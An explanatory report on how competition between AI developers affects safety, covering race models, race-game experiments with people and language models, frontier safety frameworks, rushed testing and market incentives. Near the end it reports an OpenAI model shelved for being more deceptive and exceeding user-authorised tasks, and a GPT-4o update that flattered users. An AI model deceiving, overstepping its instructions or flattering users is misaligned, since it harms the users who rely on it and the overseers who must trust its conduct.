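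The result may also help explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds everyone can be in a firm's interest if it reduces the pressure to keep up. This doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere, since a firm might also want rules that keep new competitors out.

### When to release

A developer can also cut safety by releasing a finished model before testing it properly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release immediately or wait one period to run an internal test. An immediate release reveals whether the technology is safe, but causes an accident if it isn't. If only one firm releases immediately and its technology proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market later.

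Suppose each firm's technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker 5. A firm that releases immediately therefore loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5). If the internal test is perfect, the firm learns nothing extra from an early release, so the two firms would earn the most in total by waiting.

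But suppose a firm that releases alone would later keep 80% of the market instead of half. This advantage matters only if both technologies are safe, because an unsafe rival would stay out anyway. If the two risks are unrelated, both are safe 64% of the time. With both periods weighted equally, the advantage is worth 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.192, slightly less than the loss of 0.2, so neither firm wants to go first. If the technologies have exactly the same flaws, both are safe 80% of the time and the advantage is worth 0.24, so either firm would gain by going first while the other waits. Choi and colleagues think shared flaws are likely, because developers build their systems with very similar methods.

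Early release can be stable even when the risks are unrelated. If a firm expects its rival to release now, it would serve only half the market by releasing too, so it would lose only 0.1 in the first period and still protect its later share. Each firm releases because it expects the other to, which the paper calls a race driven by the fear of missing out. In this example, neither firm would release early if going first secured only 60% of the later market.

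Competition can also lead a firm to delay release. If internal tests are poor and the firms' technologies are similar, a firm's best available test is to watch what happens when its rival releases first. With identical risks and a first-mover share of 60%, a firm expects a payoff of 0.28 over the two periods if it releases first and 0.32 if it watches and follows, so each prefers that the other go first.

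As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms in the paper's model go from releasing too early to releasing less than would maximise their joint profit. At still higher risk, neither would release early, with or without a rival. People outside the industry may welcome the delay. The paper finds that when an accident would do great harm to society, welfare is highest if neither firm releases in the first period, unless later profits and benefits count for much more than present ones.

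Better liability law doesn't remove the pressure to release early. Choi and colleagues calculate how much liability would make a firm without rivals release at the right time. The amount is less than the full harm because the firm doesn't collect the full benefit either. If consumers gain as much from the product as the firm earns, the right liability is half of the harm. Two competing firms can still release too early at that level of liability.

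### Can rivals hold back without an agreement?

Developers can watch one another for years and change course, but the models discussed so far mostly rule this out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own fixed pace. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's capability is no higher than safety research can handle. Above that point, the firms face an ongoing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits, and the risk can grow as the leader's capability moves further beyond what safety research can handle.

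The outcomes follow the same pattern as in the two-developer game. The firms race if the hazard is low. If it is high, racing is not stable, and the firms keep to the pace of safety research without any agreement. In a middle range, either can happen. Restraint is easier when safety research moves faster and when firms care more about the future, but racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

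Racing can be in the firms' interest when the hazard is low. In this model, profits grow when both firms advance, so holding back means giving up some of that growth. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year at full speed and safety research moves at half that speed. If the hazard above the safety level is constant, the firms together do better by racing as long as that hazard is below 5% a year. That would be an enormous risk for everyone else, but the firms accept it because they count only their own lost profits. According to the paper, restraint would be easier if they also bore some of society's losses.

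Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product. The longer progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts. This makes firms more tempted to break away, so restraint is harder to maintain.

This seems to contradict the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models differ in whether teams can react to each other. In the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see the other teams knows how much safety it has to give up, and the race ends there. In the longer race, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, so speeding up is less profitable. Developers release models several times a year and can react, so the longer race is probably the better guide to the value of openness. The older result may still hold for a final sprint that ends before anyone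 can respond.

### How large could the effect be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the speed of competing labs with the speed they would choose together. Three labs pass through a "takeoff" period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this period takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%.

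The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls them a scenario rather than an estimate. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then calculates how much they must care about winning for this to be their best choice. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Labs that were only impatient, and that counted only their own share of the danger, would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0075. In the model, the desire to win has to account for the difference. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but provides no independent evidence that rivalry is that strong.

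The result also depends on the assumed danger. Gan calculates how much of the gap in catastrophe risk would close if labs stopped competing for the prize but each still ignored the danger it creates for the others. Over 90% of the gap would close if racing carries a 75% risk, and 69% would close if it carries a 25% risk. If the two causes are removed in the opposite order, competition accounts for less of the gap. Its average share over both orders is 65% at the higher risk and 44% at the lower. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no degree of rivalry would make labs choose the assumed research share.

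The common rule, which stretches takeoff to 69 months, comes close to halting capability research, at least until computing power has grown a great deal. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that the labs must cut this research from 50% of their computing power to about 0.06%. The cut must be this large because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that only halves its research share finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18.

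Milder measures have much less effect. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to only 53.6%. If only one lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Audits that set no limit on speed, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, don't slow the race in this model.

### People and language models in a race game

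Experiments can at least test whether people behave as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and told them that each represented a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more. Against a rival who chose Safe, Unsafe paid 2.4 and Safe paid 1. Against a rival who chose Unsafe, they paid 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

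The more often a player chose Unsafe, the greater the risk of losing everything earned in the race if they won. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

Players chose Unsafe about as often when the risk was 90% (56.4% of the time) as when it was 60% (55.8%), although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that people would be more careful at 90%. People who accepted more risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, at 64.0%, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. In a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, neither of the higher-risk groups differs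 significantly from the 10% group.

The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the player earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 from playing Safe throughout.

The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players tended to follow their rivals. After a rival's Unsafe move, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. Part of this increase may only reflect that some pairs were more aggressive from the start. The researchers' preplanned regression, which allows each pair its own baseline, gives a much smaller estimate that falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

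The evidence is weaker for the title's claim about falling behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is statistically significant only when the analysis includes first-round choices (p = 0.048 with them, p = 0.113 without). By contrast, the estimate suggests that players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to do so again if they were ahead.

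The larger problem is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. No group developed the technology alone, so the results can't show that competition made people less careful. They are better evidence of how people respond to each other during a race, and they suggest that one side's recklessness may make the other more reckless.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56% and varied far more from player to player than most of the models did.

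The models also responded differently to the level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe 100% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 54% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% throughout. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. This comparison is rough because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

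Much of this behaviour may not be strategic. The researchers tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its comprehension of the game. It stated the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison. Telling a model that its executive liked risk, rather than avoided it, raised Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. The results are some evidence of how AI agents might act if they ran such a race, but very little evidence of how AI companies act.

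### When competition doesn't reduce safety

Nearly all of these results rely on a large prize for being ahead. In the two-developer game, this is the 80/20 split, and the outcome changes a good deal with it:

| Share of a developer that goes fast alone | Shared caution is stable if q is at least | Racing is stable if q is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.375 | 0.6 |
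| 90% | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

Racing is stable at any level of danger if the leader takes everything, but a risk of about 20% is enough to stop the race if the leader takes only 60%.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large first-mover advantage in AI. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model. A lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers may also find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. But they acknowledge that the benefit of user data may be weak if other firms can get similar data or a model soon stops learning much from it.

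*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that a first-mover advantage in AI may not exist. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, and it knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. The paper cites work arguing that in many markets these benefits outweigh those of being first. It also notes that an AI race may have no end point. Companies competing to stay ahead in such a race still have a reason to hurry when the gap is small, but a leader that is far ahead has less need to trade safety for speed.

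Companies could also agree to shrink the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which narrows the gap between winning and losing the race. For two teams with full information, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster was 42% without the agreement. It falls to about 30% if the winner gives away half of the prize and each firm values a donated dollar at half as much as one of its own. Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by signing, especially when the race is dangerous. The weak point is enforcement, because a company that had just won such a prize might be powerful enough to break its promise.

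Sharing the technology has an even stronger effect in Gan's model. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research adds. The labs would then slow to the coordinated pace on their own. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and rivals abroad can read what they publish.

The models also assume that safety work slows developers down. This is plausible for long tests before a launch, but much less so for a weapons filter that adds 1% to computing costs. If a developer loses no market share by being careful, caution is the better choice in the two-developer game at every q above zero. Where safety failures hurt the customer, competition can instead increase investment in safety. In Tsoy's model, competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

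Going slowly may not be safer. In Gan's model, danger comes partly from training new systems and partly from having powerful ones in use. Suppose all of it came from use, more capable systems were no more dangerous to have in use than weaker ones, and safety research progressed at the same rate however fast capabilities grew. A slower takeoff would then only add months of exposure, and the faster race would be safer, at least over the period the model covers, which ends with the takeoff. If the danger rises with capability, as Gan assumes, slowing down also gives safety knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous stages.

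Finally, whether developers race depends heavily on who a disaster harms. The two-developer game assumes that it ruins both developers. If it ruined only the developer that caused it, and the survivor took the whole market, a careful firm would gain from a reckless rival's ruin. Racing would then be stable only up to q = 0.31 instead of 0.6. If the harm fell entirely on outsiders, the developers would have no reason to be careful and would race at any q.

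A shared disaster deters a developer less than one might expect, because the developer can't avoid it by being careful alone. In the two-developer game, the rival's risk multiplies a developer's payoff by 1 − q whether or not the developer goes fast, so only the risk the developer adds affects its choice. Tan's *The Suicide Region* finds the same effect in a race between the United States and China, where the threat of catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision completely and the race stops only if a competitor must itself bear the losses from ruin.

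The result that great danger makes rivals careful depends on the danger being to the rivals themselves. It may hold for a loss of control that would destroy the companies, or for an accident that led governments to ban the technology for everyone, but not for fraud against third parties, which can grow a great deal without any developer losing its market.

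## What have AI companies done under competitive pressure?

The race models predict that a developer will take less care when a close rival takes little. Several companies have reserved the right to do roughly that in their frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that nine of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. These conditions are much weaker if they lapse whenever a rival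 ignores the same danger.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, explicitly allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It also promises to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and go ahead only if the overall risk of severe harm wouldn't rise meaningfully. But OpenAI itself judges whether the risk would rise, and it could easily stay more protective than a rival that has almost no safeguards.

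Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework, which it has since updated, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's thresholds have a similar effect because they depend, in the wording METR quotes, on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's model already gives the same help, Meta could argue that its own enables nothing unique. OpenAI instead compares how much its models help novices make biological weapons with how much tools from 2021 would help them. A rival's release can't change that threshold, but it can lead OpenAI to require weaker safeguards for models that cross it.

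There is a reasonable case for these clauses. If anyone can get instructions for a nerve agent from one company's model, a second company protects few people by blocking the request. But if five models offer the same dangerous help, each company can truthfully make this argument, even though blocking that help in all five would make a large difference.

### Anthropic's revised policy

The central commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally had no such exception. The company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

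In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which dropped the guarantee. Anthropic said the new version would reinforce what had worked and improve what hadn't. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, though it concedes that the situation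 it describes "has not yet arisen".

Three narrower commitments still depend on what competitors do. Two apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably doubled the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
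| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

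The table omits the most worrying case in the race models, where a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this is probably the usual case. It may also matter soon, because Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models.

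Anthropic's other commitments still apply regardless of what its rivals do. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it has promised to maintain filters at least as robust as its first generation, along with access controls and attack testing. Such filters now cost little to run. Stopping work is more expensive, and Anthropic has made that commitment depend on its competitors, as one would expect from the accident model.

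The revision also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. If the company judges that the industry's risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions, or if the trust requests a review.

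Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, maintains that making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Abandoning commitments also damages trust more broadly. In the two-developer game, restraint can depend on each developer believing that the other will hold back, and a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome does little to create that belief.

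This is the best-documented case of erosion, because the company names competition as a reason in a formal policy. Anthropic also says that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and that it can't yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It had loosened the policy before without mentioning competitors, in ways that a company under no competitive pressure might also have chosen. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one security standard had to withstand, saying they contributed little to the risks in question.

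### Shorter tests and late system cards

The reports of rushed testing are mostly about OpenAI and date from 2024 and 2025. The Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024) reported that the company fit its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

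Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI's testing periods had shortened since 2023. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release that year, but some had less than a week with o3, a more capable model. People familiar with the process blamed the pressure to release quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster.

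Both accounts could be true. A company can automate a fixed set of questions and get the same answers in less time. The search for dangers that nobody has thought of is much harder to speed up. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The evidence that competition was the cause comes from unnamed insiders, who may have been close enough to know but may also have had grievances.

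Companies have also released models before publishing their system cards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch, in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it was launching models more often to keep up with the industry. Google came close to admitting that competition affected the timing of its releases, though it did not give competition as the reason for the missing card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and said the model wasn't a frontier model and didn't need one.

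When a model card comes out weeks after the model, people are already using the model while outsiders lack the information they need to criticise its safeguards. The delay doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new one, so publishing late can now bring a legal penalty.

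### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

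OpenAI stopped a launch after a model failed a safety test, although it had strong rivals and a motive to launch on time, and had to admit the failure publicly. This is good evidence that a failed safety test can stop a launch at a leading developer, even under competitive pressure. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI handles risks that the market gives it little reason to address. A customer who gives an agent access to company files doesn't want it to deceive her or exceed its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The delay may also have lost the company little revenue, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Shelving a model that customers wanted and that endangered only other people would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's willingness to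 give up revenue.

OpenAI's earlier pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that an incident can also outweigh competitive pressure for a while when it embarrasses a company and hurts another business.

### Anthropic delays training and holds back releases

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company wanted time to tighten security and improve alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "substantial" given how close the competition was.

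Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. During such a pause, a company can still use a model internally or sell it to vetted customers, as Anthropic already does with Mythos. The pause costs revenue but does much less to slow research.

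The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, modelled the training delay's effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is this small largely because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

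A second measure may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment. Amodei proposed that the law should require every developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also modelled these waiting periods:

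| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| AI automates nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement doesn't confirm that model. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress, which it hasn't promised to do.

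Even so, the estimates are small by Amodei's own standard. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared that proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day offer to slowing to 85.

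The forecasts measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, but a delay can serve other purposes. The extra six weeks could be very useful if they make the next model much harder to steal or more reliably aligned, even if its successors arrive on almost the same day. Nobody outside the company can tell yet whether the delay will do either. Part of the benefit also goes to Anthropic itself, because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are among Anthropic's most valuable assets, and any company would want to protect them.

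Some observers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that a false claim made so publicly would invite a whistleblower. That seems right about an outright lie, but a company could truthfully announce a delay that suited its schedule.

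Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, raised a different objection. Discussing an earlier, temporary slowdown, he told Fortune (2026) in early September that ad hoc decisions weren't enough and that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Rivals can't easily respond to restraint they can't check, so a voluntary delay like this does little to make it safe for anyone else to slow down.

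Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, but the rise doesn't show how they valued it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that rumours had spread over the weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may also have moved the price.

### How much of a company's work goes to safety?

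Regular figures for safety spending would make episodes like these easier to interpret, but the leading developers publish very little about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising risks, but gives no number.

The best recent figures are staff counts. According to Nolan, Anthropic has in recent months moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These are large transfers of scarce staff, which makes it harder to dismiss the November announcement as publicity. But calculating the share of technical staff who work on safety would also require knowing how many technical staff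 the company has and how many already worked on safety.

In July 2023, OpenAI made the most specific public promise about computing power, pledging 20% of what it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. After OpenAI dissolved the team, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised computing power and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The pledge covered a fixed amount, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's total computing power grew. If the total had grown tenfold, the pledged amount would have been 2% of it.

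The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found in 2024 that about 2% of AI research articles published from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. This figure is a poor guide to any one company's safety budget, because it covers universities as well as companies and leaves out work that developers keep private, including most of their work on filters.

Other figures for the share of developers' budgets spent on safety deserve no weight, because they circulate without any account of who counted what. Even an honest company would struggle to calculate this share accurately, because some safety work also serves commercial goals. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, and securing its weights protects both the public and shareholders. A developer could double its reported safety share by reclassifying staff. Figures for narrower items,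 such as hours of attack testing before each launch or the computing power used for monitoring, would be harder to inflate and easier to compare.

### Would they have acted differently without rivals?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is stronger evidence than a chief executive's essay, since many of the signatories have no policy to defend. However, it only shows that they perceive pressure and doesn't identify a test that their employers skipped because of it.

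A company that says rivals made it relax a safeguard may be speaking frankly, but the claim is also a convenient excuse, because it shifts the blame and supports a request for rules that would bind competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, raises a similar doubt about calls for a slowdown. He agrees with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was in the lead when it asked everybody to slow down.

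Amodei argues that competition can raise standards too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Amodei reports that after a few recruits did so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety, but the only evidence for it is Amodei's recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Mowshowitz also objects that a company that must stay near the frontier to raise other companies' standards gives them a reason to go faster.

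Eleven companies followed Anthropic's example in adopting safety frameworks, which is consistent with this theory, but governments also encouraged it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later, so political pressure may explain much of the apparent imitation.

The public record is also a skewed sample. Companies announce their delays and employees leak stories about rushed tests, but journalists don't report on launches that followed adequate testing or on tests that a team quietly dropped. A count of the cases on each side would therefore depend more on who talks to journalists than on how often companies put competition ahead of safety.

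Comparing one company's decisions over time is more informative. Anthropic gave up its guarantee in February 2026 because rivals might not stop, but in November it delayed a model although no rival had agreed to do the same. It faced competition both times, so competition can't fully explain either decision. But Anthropic's position had improved. By September it had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was ahead of OpenAI, according to Karpf, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. OpenAI had also had to slow down. This sequence fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that can see its rivals takes more care as its lead grows. It also fits the simpler explanation that the models had become more dangerous, or that a summer of security incidents had frightened the people in charge.

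A better study would cover many launches and measure whether developers spend less time on safety testing when a rival has just released a model or is about to. It would need the dates when testing of each model began and ended, and a record of any tests the developer planned but didn't run. Developers have this information, and a rule requiring them to publish it with each system card would add very little work.

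## Do customers, insurers and courts reward safer models?

Customers could push AI developers to make safer models, as they do with makers of cars and baby products, even though rivals may push developers to hurry. A business that offers a chatbot to the public has an even more direct reason to want a safe one. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Large companies also buy repeatedly and employ lawyers and security specialists, so they should be harder to mislead than a parent buying a baby product.

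*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four channels through which markets could reward safety: insurers charge riskier firms more, auditors check firms' claims, large buyers write safety requirements into procurement contracts, and investors examine a company's risks during due diligence. A developer with lower risks would get capital on better terms and win more contracts, and its rivals would copy it. The paper adds that uncertainty about AI's risks keeps many large companies from adopting it, so a developer that reduced this uncertainty could sell to customers that no developer serves yet.

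They don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Buyers sometimes decline even safety features that protect themselves, and guardrails that protect strangers are harder to sell. By one account, when Ford offered seatbelts as a $27 option, only 2% of its customers bought them.

### What businesses pay for

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* names reliability, security and business value as the main issues for companies adopting AI. All three concern the buyer. A hospital, for example, wants a model that summarises patient records correctly and doesn't leak them, and it will pay more for one that does this well.

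Tomei and colleagues report that AI suppliers have tried to keep sales up by offering customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their legal losses. An indemnity gives the supplier a strong reason to prevent whatever its customers might be sued for, but it doesn't help a fraud victim who has no claim against any customer.

Businesses pay for some protection of outsiders as a by-product, for example through monitors that keep AI agents out of other companies' systems. A choice experiment could measure how much they would pay for further protection. Researchers would show purchasing managers pairs of models that differ in price, capability and how readily they help fraudsters, then infer from the choices how much the managers would pay for a model that helps fraudsters less. Asking managers whether safety matters is much less useful, since almost all will say yes and few will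 distinguish between privacy, accuracy and bioweapons.

Without good data of this kind, the best commercial evidence is Anthropic's success. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand. Particle News reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion by the start of June, so a reputation for safety didn't prevent very fast growth. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Anthropic's models were also among the most capable on sale, so the revenue figures don't show how much of the demand was for safety and how much was for good software.

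### Consumers, GPT-4o and Grok

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. Three days after the launch, following widespread mockery and complaints, OpenAI began withdrawing the update and admitted the release had been a mistake.

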